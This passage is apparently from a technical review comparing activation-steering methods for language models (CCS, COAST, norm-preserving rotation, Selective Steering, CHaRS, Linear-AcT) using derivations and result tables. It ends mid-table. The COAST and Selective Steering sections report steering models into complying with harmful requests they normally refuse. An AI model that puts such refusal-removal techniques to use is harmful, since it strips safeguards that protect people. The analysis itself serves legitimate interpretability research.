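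Some of CCS's lead may come from extra tuning, but tuning can't explain most of it. CCS has two settings, k and r, that mean-difference addition lacks, and the researchers chose them for each concept by cross-validation. They then picked the strength with the highest score, without checking it on a separate set of prompts. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1 throughout, CCS lost 0.14 to 0.19 points on *AxBench* but still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

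Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts each coordinate to match the target texts, performed closest to CCS in several settings. It edits many layers, while CCS edits one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two scored nearly the same on personality traits, at 82.9 and 83.1.

The gap between the methods also depends on how fluent the text has to be. The next table shows how much each method raised the *AxBench* score over the unsteered score, averaged over the three models, when fluency and relevance both had to reach a minimum grade out of 2. Each row includes only the concepts for which every method could meet that minimum.

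| Minimum grade | Concepts | Mean difference | Linear-AcT | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | +143% | +198% | +404% |
| 1.0 | 50 | +129% | +182% | +368% |
| 1.4 | 45 | +67% | +128% | +193% |
| 1.6 | 11 | +48% | +74% | +91% |

CCS stays ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks as the standard rises. In a narrow range of very high fluency, Linear-AcT expressed the concept more strongly than CCS on all three models, although far less strongly than CCS could at lower fluency. Linear-AcT also came out ahead on personality traits when the minimum for fluency and relevance was raised from 85 to 90, with a gain of 25% against 17% for CCS. The 25% is slightly too favorable, because it leaves out a trait for which Linear-AcT couldn't meet the standard on Gemma. Still, transport may do less damage when the goal is a mild effect and nearly perfect text.

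Human ratings show the same trade-off. Twenty-three people rated 296 replies without knowing which method had produced them, and they ranked the study's five methods in the same order as the judge model did. They gave CCS higher grades for expressing the concept but slightly lower grades for fluency and relevance. At the strengths that gave the best overall scores, CCS did better because it had more effect, not because it did less damage.

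Long conversations give better evidence that a cleaner direction protects the text. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns each on Qwen3-8B, using the steering strengths they had chosen for single replies. The table compares the first three turns with the last three. A reply counts as fluent or on-concept if it scored at least 1 out of 2.

| Method | Fluent | Fluent and on-concept |
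|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference addition | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CCS | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Prompting | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

Mean-difference addition made the model's output collapse into repetition, while output under CCS expressed the concept more often and remained mostly fluent. Both methods add a fixed vector at every token, so adding vectors doesn't inevitably cause this collapse. The comparison covers only five concepts on one model, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

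CCS needs more data than a mean difference because it also requires examples of other concepts. Five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, but Xenos and colleagues warn that the method's matrices become unreliable when each concept has very few examples.

### Minimising collateral damage

A study from May 2026 also uses the way activations vary, but reaches a less favourable result for addition. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as unintended change along directions other than the steering direction. Their method, COAST, keeps the norm constant, so it is closer to rotation than to addition. With the activation h and the steering direction d both scaled to length 1, it looks for the new activation x that minimises

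(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = c, where c is the target cosine. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. It makes a change expensive along directions where activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions most.

Suppose h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the steering direction is the first axis, and c = 0.6. Rotation along the shortest arc gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks the second and third coordinates by the same proportion. If a change in the second coordinate is weighted ten times as heavily as a change in the third, the solution is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56). This changes the second coordinate less and the third more than rotation does, and cuts the weighted change in those two coordinates by about 60%. If all changes are weighted equally, the solution is the ordinary rotation used in Spherical Steering, which Nguyen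 and colleagues call Slerp. In practice, COAST starts from that rotation and takes one step toward the minimum.

An evaluation of COAST, addition and Angular Steering measured how often each method got four models to comply with harmful requests, and how accurately the models answered 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. At the same success rate, COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than addition. It also had up to 30% higher success than Angular Steering, which kept accuracy high but often had little effect on compliance. On Gemma 2 9B, addition reduced accuracy by 10–20% when it reached a success rate of 30–40%, while Angular Steering stayed below 10% success.

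The weighting that gives COAST its name contributed little to this. Averaged over all steering strengths, COAST and plain rotation were nearly tied:

| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
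| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

Nguyen and colleagues also report that their measure of collateral damage has a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark for Qwen2.5. But they calculated the correlation across different steering strengths, and almost any measure of an edit's size would rise with strength as accuracy fell, so the result doesn't show that weighting the directions predicts damage better than simple distance does.

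Most of COAST's advantage over addition must therefore come from something it shares with plain rotation. One candidate is the constant norm, and another is a rule that makes the edit smaller for activations unrelated to the steering direction. COAST and plain rotation both calculate the target cosine by multiplying the absolute value of the activation's current cosine by a chosen setting between −1 and 1. An activation with a cosine of 0.4 can therefore end up anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while one with a cosine of 0.01 hardly moves. Addition had no such rule and pushed both activations equally hard.

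Addition was also tested at a coarse range of strengths. Nguyen and colleagues applied every method after each normalisation step, which is 64 places in Llama 3.1 8B. For addition, they used the same coefficient at all 64, a whole number from −10 to 10. Even the weakest non-zero setting therefore made 64 additions to every token, and the coefficient couldn't be lowered only at sensitive layers. The results are good evidence against adding a vector everywhere with one coefficient, but the study didn't test addition at a single well-chosen layer.

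## Does keeping the norm constant protect the output?

COAST and plain rotation both keep the norm constant, and this may be why they did less damage than addition. In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of the norm by comparing two edits that give each activation the same direction but different lengths. Keeping the norm constant made the damage worse under very strong steering and made almost no difference at more useful strengths.

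Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered towards truthfulness using TruthfulQA, positive sentiment using SST-2 and IMDB, and avoiding toxicity using CivilComments. For each model and dataset, they computed one mean-difference direction from 256 pairs of completions and used it for every operation. They edited the residual stream at every token, but only at one layer, about three-quarters of the way through the model.

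They first checked the assumption behind rotation, that an activation's direction carries the concept and its norm doesn't. They trained three linear classifiers to detect each concept, using the raw activation, the activation scaled to norm 1, and the norm alone. For sentiment in SST-2 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the classifiers were right 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% of the time, respectively. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to norm 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the classifier using only the norm never exceeded 58%.

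The assumption therefore holds for these concepts, but it leaves open whether a change in norm does harm.

### Six operations along one direction

Any activation h splits into a part along the steering direction s and a part at right angles to it. With r for the norm, c for the concept score (the cosine between h and s) and u for the direction of the remaining part,

h = r(c·s + √(1 − c²)·u)

For the toy activation (3, 4), the norm r is 5, the cosine c with the steering direction s is 0.6, and the unit vector u is the second axis. The *orthogonal part*, r√(1 − c²)·u, contains everything about the text except the component along s. Aparin and Gaintseva compared six operations, all of which keep u fixed and change only the lengths of the orthogonal part and the part along s.

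| Operation | Result | Keeps the norm | Gives every token the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αs | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | h + αs, rescaled to norm r | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with a separate α for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target score γ | r(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | h turned toward s by the same angle for every token | Yes | No |
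| Scaled rotation | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Matched addition and rotation to a target score are the pair that isolates the norm. Adding αs changes only the part along s:

h + αs = (rc + α)s + r√(1 − c²)·u

The orthogonal part keeps its full length, r√(1 − c²). If the new concept score is γ, the orthogonal part must make up a share √(1 − γ²) of the new norm, so the new norm is

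r√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²)

and the strength that produces it is

α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Rotation to the same score holds the norm at r, which leaves only r√(1 − γ²) for the orthogonal part. The two results point in exactly the same direction, and rotation simply gives a shorter vector. For an activation with norm 100 and a starting score of 0, the lengths are:

| Target score γ | Length added | Norm after addition | Orthogonal part after addition | Orthogonal part after rotation |
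|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 101 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 115 | 100 | 87 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 140 | 100 | 71 |

When steering is mild, adding a steering vector and steering at constant norm change the activation in nearly the same way. They differ substantially only when steering is strong, because addition then lengthens the activation, whereas keeping the norm constant shrinks the part orthogonal to the steering vector.

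According to the usual argument for rotation, the longer activation should be worse because it falls outside the range that later layers normally receive. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the standard deviation of the norm across generated tokens was 12.5% of the average at the steered layer, so a norm of 140 would be about three standard deviations above an average of 100.

### Results at equal concept scores

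Aparin and Gaintseva found the reverse at high target scores. Matched addition usually had much lower perplexity on Wikipedia text and higher accuracy on 300 MMLU questions than rotation. The average effect on the four behaviours was about the same, though it varied more between models and datasets. At low target scores, the two methods gave similar results on every measure.

In scaled rotation, changing β changes the length but not the direction, so it shows how much of this is due to length. In the next table, a perplexity ratio of 1 means that perplexity on Wikipedia text is unchanged, and the task gain is the average improvement in the target behaviours, in percentage points.

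| Target score γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

The paper's headline figure comes from the last row, where making the rotated activation 20% longer cut the perplexity ratio by a factor of 1.8. The effect is consistent, since the longest activation gave the lowest perplexity in every run at γ = 0.7. But a model with an ordinary perplexity of 10 would end up at about 835 instead of 1,518, and a model is ruined at either value. The task gain was also smaller than at γ = 0.3, so nobody would choose γ = 0.7.

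The gain in the behaviours had nearly levelled off by γ = 0.3. Raising γ to 0.5 added about one point but multiplied the perplexity ratio by four or five. At γ = 0.3, the extra length changed the ratio by only 0.02. The 70-billion-parameter model was somewhat more sensitive, with a ratio of 1.96 at β = 1 and 1.78 at β = 1.2. At γ = 0.1, shrinking the activation by 10% slightly improved the gain on the tasks, from 1.59 to 2.03 points, and left the perplexity ratio at 1.10.

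For activations that start with a score near 0, matched addition at γ = 0.5 is the same edit as scaled rotation with β = 1.15. The measured ratios at β = 1.1 and 1.2 were 6.88 and 6.21, so the length that addition adds to these activations probably lowers the ratio from 8 to about 6.5. At γ = 0.3, addition corresponds to β = 1.05, where the benefit is negligible.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information an activation can hold, so strong steering that takes up most of a fixed length leaves little for the rest of the text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the concept takes up about the same share of the activation's length after addition (98 out of 100) as after rotation (70 out of 71).

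Later layers add their outputs to the activation, and an output of a given size also turns a longer activation less. After strong steering, those layers compute their outputs from a badly distorted activation. Matched addition may therefore do less damage because its activations are longer, so the layers' faulty outputs turn them less. No experiment has tested this explanation.

An edit can damage the output without changing the norm. In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva held both the norm and the concept score fixed and turned the orthogonal part by 0.2 radians (about 11°). Perplexity rose by 22–23% compared with ordinary rotation, and MMLU accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Turning the orthogonal part toward directions in which activations vary a lot raised perplexity by 32–43%, while turning it toward random directions raised it by 15–21%. The test covered only a few combinations of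 model and direction, but it suggests that the information in the orthogonal part matters more than its length.

Neither damage measure in the main comparison covers the text that a steered model writes. The sweep also includes only one target score between 0.1 and 0.5, the range that matters most in practice.

The choice of a single late layer may also affect the result. Raj's best layers for two Llama models were much earlier. After an earlier edit, more layers add their outputs to the activation, so the activation's length could have a larger effect.

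### Restoring the norm after plain addition

Most researchers who use addition apply the same α to every token instead of matching each token's score. Aparin and Gaintseva matched only the average score for these methods.

Renormalised addition gives each token's activation the same direction as plain addition but restores its original norm. If addition does harm by changing the norm, restoring it should help. At most steering strengths, it made little difference to the behaviours or to perplexity. In a blog post about the study, however, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) write that renormalising made generation quality worse. In the CAM-Steer ablation by Wang and colleagues, restoring the norm also changed behaviour only slightly.

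Rotation by a fixed angle also keeps the norm, but at high average scores it raised perplexity far more than renormalised addition did. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the gap to how each method spreads its effect across tokens. If an activation's score starts at 0, adding a vector of length 98 turns it by about 44° when its norm is 100, but by less than 6° when its norm is 1,000. A rotation fixed at 44° turns both activations by that full angle.

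Such long activations occur in the Llama and Qwen models, where the first token of a text can have a far larger norm than the rest. This token acts as an *attention sink*, a position that later tokens attend to heavily regardless of its content. On Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of the norm was 7% of the average across last prompt tokens but 479% across all prompt tokens. Plain addition hardly turns the first token's activation, while a fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other. Damage to this position could therefore explain much of the gap between the two norm-preserving methods.

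It could also explain why restoring the norm did little after plain addition, yet at γ = 0.7 the norm mattered a great deal when every token had to reach the same score. Both comparisons change only the norm, but matched addition and rotation to a target score turn the first token sharply, while plain addition doesn't. Leaving the first token unsteered would be an easy way to check this, but the study doesn't include that test.

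### What Selective Steering changed

The strongest claim for norm preservation comes from *Selective Steering*, which Quy-Anh Dang and Chris Ngo published in January 2026. They argue that Angular Steering's formula does not keep the norm constant, and that this makes small models produce incoherent text. Their method uses a different rotation formula and steers only at layers where the average activations for the two sets of training prompts have opposite signs along the steering direction.

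An ablation compared the two formulas at the same layers and angle. For 104 test requests that the models normally refuse, the table shows the share of answers that one classifier judged compliant.

| Model | Angular Steering's formula | Selective Steering's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.9% | 68.3% |

Dang and Ngo conclude from these very large gaps that norm preservation is essential. But both formulas keep the norm constant. Vu and Nguyen had already given both in their paper on Angular Steering, where one turns every activation *by* the same angle and the other turns every activation *to* the same angle. Selective Steering uses the first and Angular Steering the second. For two activations whose parts in the steering plane have length 5, an angle of 90° gives:

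| Part in the plane | Turned by 90° | Turned to 90° |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| (4, −3) | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |

Neither formula changes the norm, because every result still has length 5 and the part outside the plane stays the same. Turning the two activations *by* an angle keeps them distinct, while turning them *to* an angle makes them identical within the plane.

Dang and Ngo's proof that Angular Steering changes the norm has a gap. They set the angle to 0° and show that the output generally differs from the input, then infer that its norm must differ too. But turning (3, 4) to 0° gives (5, 0), a different vector with the same norm. Nguyen and colleagues describe Angular Steering as norm-preserving, as does *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026). That paper raises a more relevant objection, that the method "collapses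 all activations onto a fixed angular direction".

The ablation therefore uses the same angle in two different ways. Turning an activation at 60° *by* 100° takes it to 160°, while turning it *to* 100° moves it only 40°. Dang and Ngo chose the angle that gave their own formula its largest effect and reused it for Angular Steering's formula, without looking for the best angle for that formula at those layers.

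The two formulas also had very different effects at that angle, so we can't tell from this comparison which does less damage at equal effect. With Angular Steering's formula, 97–98% of replies still contained a refusal phrase. The ablation includes no perplexity or benchmark scores, but one of its classifiers tends to flag broken text as unsafe, as Dang and Ngo point out, and it flagged at most 8% of these replies. The formula therefore probably had little effect of any kind at this angle.

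Another of their ablations is more informative because it uses the same norm-preserving formula throughout and changes only which layers are steered. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering the selected layers produced compliant answers to 74% of requests, compared with 31% when every layer was steered. Refusal phrases disappeared in both cases. With every layer steered, the classifier that reacts to broken text flagged 98% of replies, and when Dang and Ngo read such replies, they found incoherent or repetitive text. Keeping the norm constant evidently didn't prevent this damage, but a better choice of layers reduced it.

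In the main experiment, each method ran at its own best angle, and on two models this happens to give a nearly matched comparison. Selective Steering and the adaptive variant of Angular Steering both got compliant answers to 77.9% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 87.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, according to the same classifier as in the ablation. Averaged over five benchmarks of 100 questions each, the accuracies were:

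| Model | Unsteered | Adaptive Angular Steering | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 68.4 | 73.6 |

Selective Steering did less damage on Qwen and about the same on Llama. Since both methods keep the norm constant, the difference on Qwen must come from the choice of layers, from turning *by* an angle instead of *to* a target angle, or from the adaptive rule.

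The same experiment includes addition, but that comparison looks unreliable. On all eight models, addition and the non-adaptive version of Angular Steering have identical scores, to four decimal places, on all four measures of behaviour. Two different methods would almost never agree that closely, so one of the baselines probably contains an error. For now, Selective Steering is better evidence for choosing layers carefully than for keeping the norm constant.

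### Norm preservation combined with other safeguards

A third result that seems to favour norm preservation comes from *A Coin Flip Per Token*, a July 2026 paper by Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues. They add a sparse-autoencoder direction to a random subset of tokens. To keep the text fluent, they rescale the steered activation to its original norm, then clamp its component along the steering direction to a fixed range. They also penalise words the model has already used when it picks its next word.

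Part of the toxicity experiment on Gemma 2 2B compared output with all the safeguards on and with all of them off. With the safeguards on, perplexity fell from about 82 to 30, and repetition fell to about a third. The improvement is large, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from keeping the norm constant, because the repetition penalty lowers repetition directly and clamping can make the edit much weaker.

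Clamping after rescaling can weaken the steering and change the norm. Suppose the activation is (30, 100) and the steering direction is the first axis. The strength for toxicity on Gemma was 35, and the clamp kept the component along the steering direction between 0 and 40. Addition gives (65, 100), and rescaling to the original norm of 104 gives (57, 88). The clamp then reduces the first component to 40, which leaves (40, 88). That component has risen by 10 instead of 35, and the norm has fallen from 104 to 96.

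Eshraghi and colleagues write that the steering effect is applied identically with and without the safeguards, but they don't report how much toxicity fell in each case. If it fell less with the safeguards on, weaker steering explains part of the gain in fluency. Renormalising changed little in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, so the clamp and the repetition penalty probably account for most of the improvement.

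### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would build on scaled rotation. Researchers would fix the direction, the layer and the tokens, then try several values of β from about 0.8 to 1.5. For each β, they would adjust the target score γ until the written replies showed the same change in behaviour. They would then assess damage by comparing the fluency of those replies, repetition over long conversations, and accuracy on a test that requires written reasoning, such as GSM8K. Most of the settings should lie between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, and a second set of runs should leave the first token unsteered.

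The test should also cover steering both before and after normalisation. Aparin and Gaintseva edited the residual stream before normalisation, while Vu and Nguyen, and Nguyen and colleagues in their work on COAST, steered just after it. A longer activation after normalisation goes straight into the attention or feed-forward step, so a change in norm could do much more harm there. This may partly explain why addition did so badly against COAST, and the results from the residual stream can't rule it out.

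If a constant norm protects the output, damage at equal effect should be lowest at β = 1. If keeping the orthogonal part at full length matters more, damage should be lowest near β = 1/√(1 − γ²), the value that matched addition gives for activations with a starting score near 0. At γ = 0.3 that value is 1.05, so the two rules differ by only 5% in length. In the residual stream, the choice between them is therefore unlikely to matter much at the strengths people use.

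## Does transport do more than add the mean difference?

Transport methods are meant to protect the output by matching the target distribution instead of keeping the norm constant. But under simple assumptions, the best transport map just adds the mean difference.

The map that Singh and colleagues derived for matching the mean and covariance is also the transport map between two Gaussian distributions. Suppose the source and target activations have the same covariance, Σ. The matrix in that map is then

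W = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2) = Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) = I

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. What remains is h′ = h + (μₜ − μₛ), or mean-difference addition at α = 1. As Abdullaev and colleagues point out, addition is therefore already optimal transport if each set of activations forms one bell-shaped cluster and both clusters have the same covariance. Transport can improve on it only where one of those assumptions fails.

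How much a difference in spread matters depends on how far apart the means are. For one coordinate with standard deviations σₛ and σₜ, the squared transport distance between the two distributions is

(μₜ − μₛ)² + (σₜ − σₛ)²

Addition removes the first term and leaves the second. In the earlier example, where 1, 2 and 3 had to become 5, 5.5 and 6, the first term is 12.25 and the second is 0.17, so addition closes 99% of the gap even though the target values are half as spread out as the original ones. If the means were 0.5 apart, it would close 60%.

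Rodríguez and colleagues found that activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B have unequal standard deviations, which is why Linear-AcT rescales each coordinate. Yet Mean-AcT, which only shifts activations, damaged that model's output no more than Linear-AcT did. They also found that most of the activation distributions have a single peak, but the activations could still form clusters, because groups in a space of 2,304 dimensions can overlap along every coordinate.

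### Cluster shifts and their average

CHaRS shifts different clusters by different vectors. It assumes that the source and target clusters in each pair have equal covariances, so the map for each pair just adds a vector. Any advantage over adding a single vector must come from shifting some activations differently from others. Makarov (2026) proved in *One Vector or Many?* that these shifts always average to the mean difference.

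As before, aᵢ and bⱼ are the cluster centres and Pᵢⱼ is the transport plan. Source cluster i contains a share pᵢ of the source activations, and target cluster j contains a share qⱼ of the target ones. The amounts leaving cluster i must add up to pᵢ, and the amounts arriving at cluster j must add up to qⱼ. Each source cluster moves from its centre to the average of its destinations, a displacement of

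Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ bⱼ − aᵢ

Multiplying by pᵢ and adding up over the source clusters gives

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ bⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ
= Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ
= μₜ − μₛ

The second line first sums the mass arriving at each target cluster. The third line follows because the average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, is the overall mean. The proof doesn't require the plan to be optimal, so the result holds for any transport plan.

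Suppose the source clusters are at 0 and 4, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the target clusters are at 2 and 6, with equal shares. The means are 1 and 4, so the mean difference is 3. The optimal transport plan sends two-thirds of the first cluster to 2, and the remaining third and all of the second cluster to 6.

| Plan | Shift of the cluster at 0 | Shift of the cluster at 4 | Weighted average |
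|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 3.33 | 2 | 3 |
| Every cluster spread equally over both targets | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Most expensive | 4.67 | −2 | 3 |

During steering, an activation h gets a mixture of these displacements, Σ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ, with more weight on nearby clusters. Subtracting the identity above from this mixture shows how far the push departs from plain addition:

push − mean difference = Σ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ) Dᵢ

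If an activation's weights equal the cluster shares, it moves by exactly the mean difference, whichever transport plan is used. In the example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 move it by 3, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 move it by 3.07 under the optimal plan. An activation moves by about 3.33 or 2 only when nearly all its weight is on one cluster.

The width of the routing, σ, decides which of these happens. In the released CHaRS code, the weights are

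wᵢ(h) ∝ pᵢ exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / (σm))

where m is the median squared distance from h to the cluster centres. Suppose four equally large clusters lie at squared distances of 90, 100, 100 and 110. At σ = 1, the nearest cluster gets 28% of the weight and the farthest gets 23%, so the push is nearly the plain average. At σ = 0.1, they get 53% and 7%.

### CHaRS at its released settings

The released code for toxicity uses σ = 1 and four clusters on each side. It clusters the averages of whole texts but steers single tokens. Makarov found that a typical token is so far from all four centres that they look almost equally distant. The token's cluster weights therefore differ from the cluster shares by only about 2%, so the average push was within 3% of the mean difference.

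To check whether the generated text differed too, Makarov steered Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B away from toxicity. The maps came from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. Each model continued 3,000 fairly toxic prompts with up to 50 tokens each. The classifier toxic-bert scored the continuations, and another language model measured their perplexity.

When applied at one layer, CHaRS and addition did not differ significantly in toxicity. At strength 2, they produced identical text for 54% of prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

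Makarov also used the CHaRS developers' code to steer every layer, and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, which adds the remaining mean difference at each point. A significance test can easily miss a small difference, so Makarov set margins for equivalence before the run. The methods counted as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay within ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity. They were equivalent by this standard in all eight tests.

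| Model and strength | Toxicity, CHaRS relative to Mean-AcT | Perplexity, CHaRS relative to Mean-AcT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to +0.4) |
| Gemma, 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite, 0.5 | +3.1% (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Granite, 1 | +1.2% (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2% (−0.6 to +0.9) |

This is strong evidence that CHaRS at these settings is a more complicated form of addition, at least for toxicity in small models. It doesn't cover the larger models on which Abdullaev and colleagues reported the largest gains over Linear-AcT. It also may not apply to harmful requests, because there CHaRS clusters last-token activations. When Makarov fitted the maps to last tokens, CHaRS at strength 3 left 34% less toxicity than addition on Granite, but the difference on Gemma wasn't significant.

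### A map that treats tokens differently

The identity also suggests how to build a clustered map that isn't just addition. Makarov's *selective map* groups individual tokens into 32 clusters on each side and uses narrow routing (σ = 0.1). It also uses a sharp plan, which sends each source cluster to about two target clusters instead of nearly all of them.

At strength 3, the selective map left 37–39% less toxicity than addition on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite, across three random starts of the clustering. It also left less toxicity in 27 of 28 further comparisons, which varied the layer, the clustering and the model's numerical precision. But addition itself removed most of the toxicity. On Gemma, toxic-bert rated 50 of 3,000 continuations as probably toxic with addition and 26 with the selective map. On Granite, the counts were 128 and 30.

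At the same strength, the selective map also did somewhat more damage, with perplexity 17% higher than addition's on Granite. But it did less damage when the two methods reduced toxicity equally. Addition needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match the selective map at strength 3. At those settings, perplexity was 7.2% lower with the selective map on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite, and the output was slightly less repetitive.

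The difference was similar on harmless prompts. When Makarov matched addition to the selective map at strength 2, addition raised perplexity on these prompts by 0.15 more than the map did on Gemma and by 0.44 more on Granite.

The gains come only with strong steering. At strength 1, the selective map didn't reduce toxicity significantly more than addition. At strength 3, addition raised perplexity by about a third over the unsteered model, and many users would therefore choose a weaker setting.

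The size of the advantage also depends on the classifier. Toxic-bert was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, so the maps may be especially good at removing what it detects. The next table shows how far the selective map's average score was below addition's under three classifiers.

| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
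|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-bert | 16% | 39% | 29% | 61% |
| Offensive language | 3% | 9% | 7% | 18% |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 12% | 21% | 28% | 56% |

The advantage holds on Granite under all three classifiers. On Gemma, it holds under the offensive-language classifier only at strength 3, and the ToxiGen result isn't significant at either strength. When Makarov matched toxicity using the other classifiers, including a commercial one called JEV, the selective map's perplexity at strength 3 was 4–6% lower than addition's on Gemma and 3–7% lower on Granite. The selective map probably does preserve fluency better than addition, but by less than the toxic-bert figures suggest.

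### A better single vector

Another of Makarov's maps raises doubts about whether tokens needed different pushes. It uses the same 32 clusters and plan, but with very wide routing and without weighting clusters by size. Every token therefore gets nearly the same push, the unweighted average of the displacements. In the one-dimensional example, that would be (3.33 + 2) / 2 = 2.67 instead of 3. Applying this *nearly constant map* is close to adding a single vector, though that vector is not the mean difference.

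It beat addition too. These are its results and the selective map's, both relative to addition:

| Model and strength | Toxicity, selective | Toxicity, nearly constant | Perplexity at matched toxicity, selective | Perplexity at matched toxicity, nearly constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 | −16% | −22% | −3.4% | −1.8% |
| Gemma, 3 | −39% | −30% | −7.2% | −2.0% |
| Granite, 2 | −29% | −14% | −7.2% | −2.2% |
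| Granite, 3 | −61% | −29% | −12.5% | −7.5% |

Part of the nearly constant map's advantage at equal strength comes from moving tokens 4–10% further along the mean difference than addition does. Matching toxicity corrects for this, and then only the 7.5% reduction in perplexity on Granite is significant. On that model, at least, a slightly different single vector did less damage than the mean difference. Xenos and colleagues similarly found that a cleaner direction outperformed both Linear-AcT and ordinary mean-difference addition.

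The selective map may still do more than add the mean difference. On Granite at strength 3, it left significantly less toxicity than the nearly constant map, and on Gemma it had lower perplexity at matched toxicity. But the two maps differ in both routing width and weighting, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

Makarov found that the selective map pushes function words and punctuation 11–17% less along the mean difference than addition does, and pushes words typical of toxic comments about as hard or slightly harder. Its protection may therefore partly resemble that of capping, which leaves alone activations that don't need correction. The clusters mostly sort tokens by grammatical role rather than by kinds of toxicity such as insults and threats, whereas the usual argument for CHaRS is that each cluster represents a different form of the concept.

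When routing is narrow, a bad transport plan can do far more damage than addition. Makarov tested the selective map with the same blurred plan as the CHaRS code, and at strength 3 the text broke down into repeated fragments. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell to 53% on Gemma and 63% on Granite, compared with about 90% for addition. Perplexity on Gemma fell as the text got worse.

A likely reason is that a blurred plan sends every source cluster to nearly the same point. In the one-dimensional example, it moves the cluster at 0 by 4 and leaves the cluster at 4 in place, so both end up at 4. If the clusters represent different kinds of words, this removes information that later layers need. Wide routing prevents the damage because it moves each token by nearly the average shift.

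### Shifting and rescaling on six models

The other way transport could improve on addition is by accounting for unequal spread. The broadest comparison of Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT is in Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, which uses both as baselines for its own method, A-LQR, on six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

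A-LQR borrows a controller from engineering, the linear quadratic regulator. At each layer, it sets a target for the activation's component along the mean-difference direction. The target is a chosen strength λ times the length of the mean difference at that layer. With v for the direction, scaled to length 1, and β for the target, it adds

(β − v·h) K v

to the last token's activation. The matrix K comes from a linear approximation of how each layer responds to a change. Skifstad and colleagues compute it in advance, balancing missed targets against large edits. If the target is 4, an activation with a component of 1 gets 3Kv, and one with a component of 6 gets −2Kv. A-LQR therefore uses the ordinary mean difference to choose its targets, but adapts the size of the edit to each activation and can change its direction.

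To measure toxicity, each model continued 1,000 prompts in each of five runs. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, with the perplexity of the output in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
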